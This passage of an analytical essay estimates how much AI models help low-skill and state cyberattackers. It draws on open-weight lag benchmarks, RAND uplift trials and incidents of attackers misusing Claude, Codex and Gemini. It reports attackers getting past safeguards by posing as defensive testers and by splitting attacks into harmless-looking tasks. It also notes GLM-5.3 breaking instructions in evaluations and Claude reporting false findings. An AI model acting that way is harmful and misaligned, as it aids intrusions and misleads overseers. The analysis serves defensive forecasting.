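|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

AISI rented the open-weight models from other hosts, so actual bills may differ. At these prices, an attacker could buy about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra runs help with a task that the model sometimes solves, but not with a step where it always gets stuck. A higher token limit for each attempt can also help. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million let GPT-5.3-Codex handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. A lag measured with equal numbers of tokens may therefore overstate the lag for an attacker who spends the same money on a cheaper model.

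AISI did little to tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. That matters little for comparing models, but it makes the results a poor guide to success against a well-defended company. AISI also warned that the study's results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

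### Projecting from April 2026

Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so an open-weight equivalent should have appeared four to seven months later, between August and November 2026.

In July there was good reason to doubt this projection. AISI had measured the age of the closed models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, all of which came from before the April jump. A forecaster needs to know how long open-weight models will take to catch up with today's best closed models, which can be a different number. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the problem using OpenAI's o1-preview, which DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether to assign that gap to the date of o1-preview or the date when R1 caught up. The choice matters after a jump, though not while both kinds of model improve at a steady pace.

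Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. On the old trend, closed models would have reached that level around November 2026, and open-weight models, four to seven months behind, would have reached it roughly between March and June 2027. The August-to-November projection therefore assumed that open-weight developers could reproduce the jump as quickly as they had reproduced ordinary progress. AISI said at the time that it was unclear whether the April models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

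### How the projection turned out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, slightly before the projected period. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the leading US models' overall score on ExploitBench.

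| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was well short of the April models, as the projection had implied for July. But it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone.

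The Decoder suggests that K3's cyber scores trailed its general scores because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced offensive work. A US official had accused Moonshot of such training, but the explanation is still a guess. GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities equal to those of a model from February, but its overall capabilities equal to those of a model from the previous December. So a forecaster shouldn't use general benchmarks to infer how far a model lags in cyber capabilities.

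A closer match came on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model at Anthropic and likened it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits unaided (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Abdullahi described the match as near, not exact (*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Taken at face value, the test puts GLM-5.3 almost five months behind Mythos Preview.

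Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a dangerous open-weight rival helps to justify Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a less dramatic estimate for Epoch AI, in which GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap is counted back from August, those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Some test scores may also overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing firm Irregular saw it succeed at multistage attacks but also break its instructions in separate evaluations.

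An experiment on real software supports the higher estimate, at least for exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. The attacks on the most recent versions also used a flaw that nobody had published. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

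Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. The two models performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after, and AISI concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged. Mythos 5 was two months newer than Mythos Preview and presumably at least as capable, so an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview for network attacks existed by November at the latest.

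The projection therefore held, and the alternative based on the old trend was several months too late. But the projection has been tested on only one jump, so the next lag could be longer. The tests measured skill at exploits and network attacks, whereas defenders' best-known results came from searching huge amounts of source code for unknown flaws. An open-weight model with Mythos Preview's skill at exploits could probably search about as well, but these tests don't establish that.

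### Public release with safeguards

A model can be on sale to everyone while attackers still lack most of its offensive ability. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Treating November as the date when attackers got this model confuses Fable with Mythos. A better first guess for when attackers could have an unrestricted equivalent is four to seven months later, between March and June 2027.

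Published scores make this mistake easy. The UK and US institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the leading US scores in the table above are for systems that ordinary customers couldn't buy. Anthropic did the same in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which found that the company's public models could turn patches into exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

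In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. This comparison comes from the company that sells Claude and covers only the techniques it tried. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways past the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can repair such failures in a closed model once it learns of them, but a fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

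A refusal rate doesn't measure how much uplift attackers lose. A safeguard that blocks only exploit-writing removes the help a low-skill attacker most needs, but matters little to a state service whose own staff can write exploits. Participants in trials with public chatbots met refusals too, and the effect depended on what they could do without the chatbot. The useful measure for a safeguarded product is how well an attacker does with the safeguards on, compared with using the best unrestricted model available to them.

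Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, but they can try to remove the model's hacking skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive capabilities, and Maier notes that the company did so before publishing the weights and concentrated on exploit-writing. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Attacking a network full of known weaknesses takes different skills from writing a new browser exploit, so Moonshot may have reduced the model's exploit-writing ability but left much of the danger in place.

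Attackers can also lose access to a model after its public launch. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### Why attacks don't follow on the same schedule

The lag in benchmark scores is the time one model takes to match another on a set of tests. The lag in attacks also includes the time attackers need to obtain the new model, build a working setup around it, choose victims and succeed against them. In the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment before they could attack a version for $1,000. A criminal might do it for less, especially by copying somebody else's setup,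 but the $1,000 covers only repeating an attack that already works.

An exploit is also only part of an attack. Anthropic's study of n-days says attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, although exploit development has historically been the tightest bottleneck. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) notes that the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits the attacker's page. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, however, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If that is right, attacks could rise before open-weight models match the best exploit-writing model, or stay flat for a while after they do.

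Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's threshold and that there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights came out. A few weeks later, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. A month is little time for effects to become visible, since attackers have to adapt and investigators have to discover what happened.

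Defenders also use the lag to fix software that attackers will later search. An attacker who got an equivalent model in November was searching code that defenders had been searching with Mythos Preview since April. But maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Mythos Preview found, so many were probably still there for the attacker to find.

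## Estimating the help to low-skill attackers

Low-skill attackers can't find new vulnerabilities unaided, but that is only one of their obstacles. They also have to pick a target and a method, install the right software, run it, and understand the output. Commands often fail, and they have to work out why and try something else. After getting into one machine, they have to move through a live network, finding passwords and reaching other machines without alerting anyone.

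An attacker must succeed at every stage of an attack, so help with just one may change little. Suppose a beginner has a 30% chance of getting started, a 20% chance of then finding a way in, a 30% chance of recovering from the errors that follow, and a 20% chance of getting through the network. Multiplied together, these give about a 0.4% chance of managing all four. A tool that finds a way in 90% of the time raises this to 1.6%, while an agent that manages every stage 70% of the time raises it to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an excellent bug-finder could help a beginner less than a fairly good all-round assistant would.

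A published vulnerability appears to help an attacker only with getting into a system. Beginners often don't need a new one for that, because many systems have old flaws or weak passwords. How the model found the flaw can matter more than the flaw itself. Mythos Preview did its own testing and debugging, which is evidence that it can run tools and recover from errors for someone. The agents worked in sealed containers, so this isn't evidence about live networks.

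### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give people the same tasks with and without AI. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, did this for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people eight hours to attempt three attack chains built from capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable machines to retrieve hidden text. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

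The completion gains mentioned earlier, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, were on the easiest chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose, for illustration, that it had four groups of 40 (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and that 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. Lower completion rates would narrow the interval, but it would still be more than 20 points wide. So the lack of a significant result is poor evidence that AI didn't help novices. The comparison between novices and technical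 participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates. RAND calls the evidence for a larger gain among novices limited.

The result is firmer for the harder chains. If nobody in a group of 78 succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 4%. With success that rare in both groups, the chatbots of 2025 can't have raised the success rate much.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not improve their performance as much on later questions. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of a single newcomer to capture-the-flag contests, also found that AI helped by providing structure and an overview at the start. That newcomer was a skilled IT professional, and AISI gives a data analyst as an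 example of someone its easiest tasks would suit. "Novice" in this literature can therefore mean someone with more technical experience than many low-skill attackers have.

Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to send three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from products with safeguards, and an attacker running an open-weight model might get fewer refusals.

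A smaller experiment found a clearer gain by counting steps instead of finished attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks. Some had code written by mid-2025 models, and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis compared results task by task and estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform a person without it, where 50% means no difference. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the result was not significant.

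Weaker participants gained most, with those below the 60th percentile closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may not be due to the AI. If the study ranked participants by their unaided scores, the weakest would have caught up a little anyway, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. One extra step is also far short of a break-in. Both experiments suggest that the models of 2025 helped beginners get started, but that most beginners still got stuck later.

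### The re-test with an agent

RAND repeated the same challenges with newer AI and published a very different result in June 2026. Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get past hung processes.

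The change from chatbot to agent probably explains part of this. Chatbot users have to type the suggested commands themselves, make sense of any errors and report back. An agent runs the commands, reads the errors and tries again, so it takes over two of the things beginners find hardest. But RAND changed the model at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The re-test measured only the agent's performance. It had no novices or control group, so it can't show how many beginners would have installed Claude Code, given it a workable instruction and noticed when it hung. The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution. In one case a model benefited from progress another model had already made on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low for an attacker starting from nothing.

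The earlier trial still provides a rough baseline. Almost nobody finished the harder chains in 2025, even with a chatbot. If half of all beginners could get the agent running and it always succeeded, as it did for RAND, uplift on those chains would be about 50 percentage points over both no AI and the older chatbots. If nine in ten could, uplift would be about 90 points. RAND expects installation to become less of a barrier, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

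These figures apply only to undefended machines. In RAND's tests, no one was watching for an intruder, resetting passwords or disconnecting machines, and RAND concludes that future tests need active defenders. Tests of whole attacks have also given less impressive results than tests of single skills. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, only one of 18 models could carry out a complete attack, although many of the others could find flaws, write exploits and gain access. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it would probably have gained more from reporting a higher count.

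An attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill with money. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks. Using more computing improved results by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator. The models have also improved since RAND's re-test. In December, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Safeguards may keep beginners with ordinary accounts from getting as much out of those models as AISI did.

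### Whether AI helps beginners or experts more

If AI helps beginners most, it should narrow the gap between them and experts. A competition in November 2025 seemed to show the opposite, and SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew that conclusion in its headline. Hack The Box, a security training company, ran the contest over 72 hours with 36 challenges. It compared 120 teams of people directing AI agents with 958 teams that used no AI. These are the ratios from Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*:

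| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI's effect on how many challenges a team solved was smallest among the best teams, which fits the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill, but its effect on speed was largest among those same teams. SecurityBrief reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The solve rates are a better guide to how much AI helps low-skill attackers, because speed matters less to someone who would otherwise fail.

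Part of the narrowing occurs because the best human team solved all 36 challenges, a score no AI team could have beaten. The best AI team solved 32. The trend also depends on how the gap is measured. AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% on the "very easy" challenges, compared with 19.1% for human teams, and 20.1% on the "easy" ones, compared with 5.9%. The ratio therefore rises from 2.2 to 3.4, while the difference falls from about 24 points to 14. Hack The Box's overall figure of 3.2 is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so a few challenges that hardly any human team solved can push it up.

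The teams also chose whether to use AI. Those that could connect an agent to the competition platform may have been more skilled or more committed, which would inflate AI's apparent benefit. The figures for the top 5% are also uncertain, because 5% of 120 teams is only six. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams as slightly slower on average across all solving teams. Hack The Box's speed figures compare median times, which may explain the disagreement.

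Research on actual criminals gives less support to the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that, until the end of 2025, low-skill members of cybercrime communities got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. In 2026 many of them took up "vibe coding" (describing a program to a model and using whatever it writes), but only people who were already skilled did so effectively.

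Given this finding, the experiments may underestimate what beginners can do without AI, and so overestimate how much AI helps them. Real beginners can use ready-made scripts, but few laboratory exercises come with a script that solves them. On the other hand, the study appeared in March 2026, so it covers little of the period in which agents like the one RAND tested were widely available.

### The FortiGate break-ins

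*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes what one fairly unskilled attacker did with AI. FortiGate firewalls control traffic in and out of an organisation's network. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any FortiGate vulnerability. The attacker scanned the internet for management pages that should not have been public and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked on devices that required only a password.

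Each firewall's settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used AI-written scripts to decrypt and sort these settings, then logged in to the internal networks. In several organisations they copied the entire database of account credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware.

The attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services throughout to plan, write tools and choose commands. Once, they gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach machines they couldn't get into. Amazon did not name the services, according to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*.

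AWS rates this attacker's own skill as low to medium, and the AI didn't turn them into an expert. They could run standard tools but couldn't compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed. Their notes describe attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities that failed because the target had installed the patch, had closed the port or was running a different version. When defences held, the attacker moved on to another target.

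AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. That is an expert's judgement, and nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI. Criminals could scan for exposed devices and guess passwords long before language models existed, so AI may have helped only modestly in getting through the firewalls. It probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to make sense of hundreds of unfamiliar networks. The break-ins used no new vulnerabilities, so a forecaster counting the bugs that AI had found would have seen no sign of the attack.

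A few months later, another attacker got past the point where this one had failed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that OALABS researchers recovered. The attacker ran stolen installations of Claude Code on somebody else's server, whose owner found the files. Many of the prompts were as vague as "recon this". Claude researched the targets' exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploit code and collected data. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* shows that part of the work was developing exploits for n-days.

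The sessions include break-ins at 14 or more companies but no sign that the attacker made any money. Claude refused only nine times and OpenAI's Codex once, mostly when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. AI may therefore help low-skill attackers break in much more than it helps them make money, at least for now. This case resembles RAND's re-test on real targets, but we can't tell from the logs how a similar attacker would have done without an agent.

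Both attackers became known because they left their files where others could find them. The prompt logs in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also come from attackers' mistakes. These cases prove that some unskilled people succeed with AI, but they can't show what share do, because many who tried and failed will have left nothing worth publishing.

### Organisations with weak defences

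The FortiGate attacker's habit of moving on to easier targets fits an argument Murphy and Stone made six months earlier in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). They write about "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone argue that because there are so many easy targets, the number of attacks has depended mainly on the supply of skilled attackers.

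They argue that an attack is worth making when its chance of success times the money it would earn exceeds its cost. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm earns $5,000 and one attempt in 20 succeeds, so an attempt earns $250 on average. Somebody whose time is worth $500 a day won't spend a day on it. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the firm becomes worth attacking, although neither its software nor its defences have changed. These figures are invented, but the point holds for any target that was safe only because attacking it took too much work.

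Defenders also have AI, and many people think heavy spending on both sides eventually favours defenders, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a determined defender can find most of them. Murphy and Stone reply that this assumes defenders will spend the money. Many firms increase their security budgets only after a successful attack.

The argument is less convincing about how many attacks will follow. AI doesn't remove the risk of arrest, and the attacker in the OALABS case apparently couldn't turn access into money. If collecting a ransom or selling data still takes skill, easier break-ins will raise the number of profitable attacks by less than calculated. But new vulnerabilities matter little for this group of victims, since an attacker can use flaws and passwords that have been available for years.

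### A test for bug-hunting results

A bug-hunting result is stronger evidence about low-skill attackers when its operators used less expertise and its model was more widely available. Beginners would have to do without whatever an expert contributed, and they can't use a model that its developer hasn't released.

Expertise here means the security knowledge the operators applied, whatever their qualifications. RAND's researchers know a great deal about security but kept that knowledge out of their prompts. Operators can also apply expertise without noticing, when they choose a promising target, point the model at the right function, stop an unproductive run or discard false alarms. A write-up that omits these steps probably makes the task look easier than it was.

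Attackers can use closed models as well as open-weight ones. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers in the Talos logs varied in skill and mostly used closed models, whose safeguards they easily got around. Availability also depends on price. Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes tests by XBOW in which cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, could largely complete moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had failed six months earlier. XBOW also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for GPT-5, and that it did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. Attackers targeting a company's website rarely have the source code, so better performance without it is more useful to them than a higher score at reading code.

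The security company Forescout tested whether a person with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It ran the models as agents with access to a command line and analysis tools. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that some public models now find and exploit vulnerabilities without elaborate prompting. False positives were still common, and only a few models handled the harder tasks well.

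The table applies the test to Forescout's result and three from earlier sections.

| Result | Expertise the operators used | Availability of the model | Weight as evidence about low-skill attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep's SQLite bug (2024) | High: vulnerability researchers with purpose-built tools | The model was public, but the tools were Google's own | Very little |
| Overnight exploit by Anthropic engineers without security training (2026) | Low, though they had a lab's resources | Restricted to Anthropic and its partners | Little at the time, more once attackers have an equivalent model |
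| Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3 (2026) | High: researchers spent over $100,000 on preparation | Anyone can download it | Little, unless somebody shares a working setup |
| Forescout's tests | Low: simple prompts and standard tools | Public | Considerable, for the easier tasks |

Even a result that does well on both counts concerns new flaws, which beginners seldom need. It is mainly useful as evidence about exploit-writing. An agent that can write a working exploit for a flaw it has just found can probably write one for an n-day, which a beginner is more likely to use.

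## Estimating the help to states and organised criminals

Unlike beginners, states and organised criminal groups employ people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and they can build software around a model and pay for long searches. A defender's bug-hunting result is therefore much better evidence of what these groups could do with the same model than of what a beginner could do. But AI doesn't necessarily help them more, because they were finding flaws and breaking into well-defended organisations before language models existed.

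### A search that resembles the defenders'

The closest known match to a defender's pipeline appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. The group decrypted the built-in software of network appliances and loaded it into a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. Agents searched the components in parallel, using a growing file of notes on past flaws, and had to give evidence for any flaw they suspected. The system then wrote exploit code, tested it on laboratory copies of the product and revised it until it worked.

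One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Some may prove less significant than they first appear, as many of the defenders' candidates did under review. But in its own lab, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it also built working exploits for several families of appliance. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of appliance at government organisations, but doesn't report that any attempt succeeded.

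Whether this attacker was well resourced is less clear. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic treats the operation as espionage, and the group's automated reading of foreign military documents matched a state's interests, but the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. If students could run a foundry like this, a state service could presumably run a better one.

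States can also get inputs that outside defenders lack. Google reported that the China-linked spies behind Brickstorm, a 2025 malware campaign, targeted companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. Attackers can steal computing power too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes one attacker who used an exposed access token to rent high-performance processors at a victim's expense.

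The best models were harder to get. Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, without success. Through August 2026, the attackers Anthropic caught were using models that anyone could buy, and open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview had barely begun to appear.

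### Gains in cost, speed and number of targets

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows why an attacker's chance of success can be a poor measure of what AI adds. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

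In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to Claude.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. If that means four of 30 targets, the success rate was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 31%. To estimate uplift from this, a forecaster would need to know how many of the same organisations the group would have broken into by its usual methods, which nobody outside the group knows. A skilled team that gave each target its full attention might have done as well or better. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators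 had to check its claims.

The group could still have gained a great deal. Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. Without the AI, if the same staff had needed to do all the work themselves, they could have handled only three to six targets. At the same 13% success rate, they could have expected less than one break-in instead of four. In this calculation U, the change in the chance of success per attempt, is zero, but the number of break-ins rises five to ten times. The calculation overstates the AI's help, because Claude did some useless work that a skilled team would have skipped. Even so, an estimate for a well-resourced attacker should include successes per month or per dollar as well as the chance of success per attempt.

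Later cases also show gains in speed. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, which it links to Midnight Blizzard. The operation's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic argues, as Murphy and Stone did about small firms, that cheaper attacks make more targets worth attacking.

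Autonomy matters mainly because it lets the same people run more attacks at once. It doesn't necessarily make the attacks more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 account, a person directed every step.

Google's reports show how quickly autonomy has increased. In November 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, described a suspected China-linked attacker who used Gemini for help at many stages of a break-in, and classed this as a gain in productivity more than a new capability. By September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the group was describing an automated system that China-linked spies with a history of targeting governments had built to break into networks and do the work that follows. The system queried Claude, Gemini or Codex through a tool that switched between them, and it helped create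 custom exploit scripts and targeted phishing messages.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) gives a more cautious account of the same report, describing a Chinese group as experimenting with AI tools to build such a pipeline. Neither account mentions a confirmed victim of the pipeline or a new vulnerability it found. SiliconANGLE adds that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous pipeline used on real targets. The September report is therefore good evidence that states want and are building these systems, but weak evidence of how well they work.

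That changed within ten weeks. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that both state-linked groups and criminals were adopting systems of cooperating agents. Turning flaws into attacks without human help makes attackers much faster, but it isn't by itself evidence that AI discovers flaws for them, because an agent can do the same with an n-day.

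### The argument from scarcity

So far AI looks like a way to carry out familiar attacks with less effort. The opposing view is that easier discovery removes a shortage of exploits that limited even states. Anthropic's September account of the exploit foundry lists two historical limits on cyber operations: the supply of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them. A zero-day loses much of its value once a victim notices it and the software's maker fixes the flaw, so a state with only a few will save them for important targets. If it can find a dozen more each month, it can use them on targets it would once have left alone.

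As an invented example, suppose an exploit costs $500,000 to develop and works on ten targets before somebody catches it. That is $50,000 per target. If AI cuts the development cost to $20,000, the cost per target falls to $2,000, and a target worth $10,000 to the attacker becomes worth attacking. The state could have attacked that target before, so this too is a reduction in cost, but it could be large enough to change who has to worry about zero-days.

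How much AI bug-hunting helps states and organised criminals depends on whether a lack of exploits was holding them back, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic thinks AI's help across the whole attack is a greater danger than its ability to produce exploits in bulk. The attacks it saw mostly involved stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password gains little from easier access to zero-days.

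Exploits will probably also become cheap for some products long before others. The foundry worked on network appliances and security products. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox cheaply but failed against Chrome. A state may therefore have plenty of exploits for office firewalls while those for Chrome remain scarce.

### The zero-day that criminals made with AI

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) contains the best-known evidence that attackers have begun to find zero-days with AI. It describes prominent criminals who planned a mass attack together. One of their exploits was a Python script that used a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that follows a password. The attacker first needed a valid username and password, but the bulk trade in stolen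 passwords makes that less of an obstacle for criminals.

The flaw was a logic error in which a developer had written an exception that made the code trust something it shouldn't have. Exploiting a flaw like this doesn't crash anything, so a fuzzer would probably miss it. Google argues that leading language models can work out what a developer meant the code to do, and so are good at noticing where the code contradicts that intent.

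Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals both to discover the flaw and to build the exploit. The script contained many tutorial-style explanatory comments, detailed help menus, very tidy formatting and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. The flaw was a logic error, which gives some support to Google's view, but people find logic errors too.

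Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, and it doesn't name another model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the criminals got around a company's safeguards or ran an open-weight model themselves, or how long after the model's release they began using it.

The planned attack may never have happened. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' implementation mistakes probably interfered with its use, and that a patch is available. The case is strong evidence that criminals had an AI-written zero-day exploit by May 2026, moderate evidence that AI found the flaw, and no evidence of harm to victims. The case alone can't show uplift, because prominent criminals might have found or bought another zero-day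 without AI.

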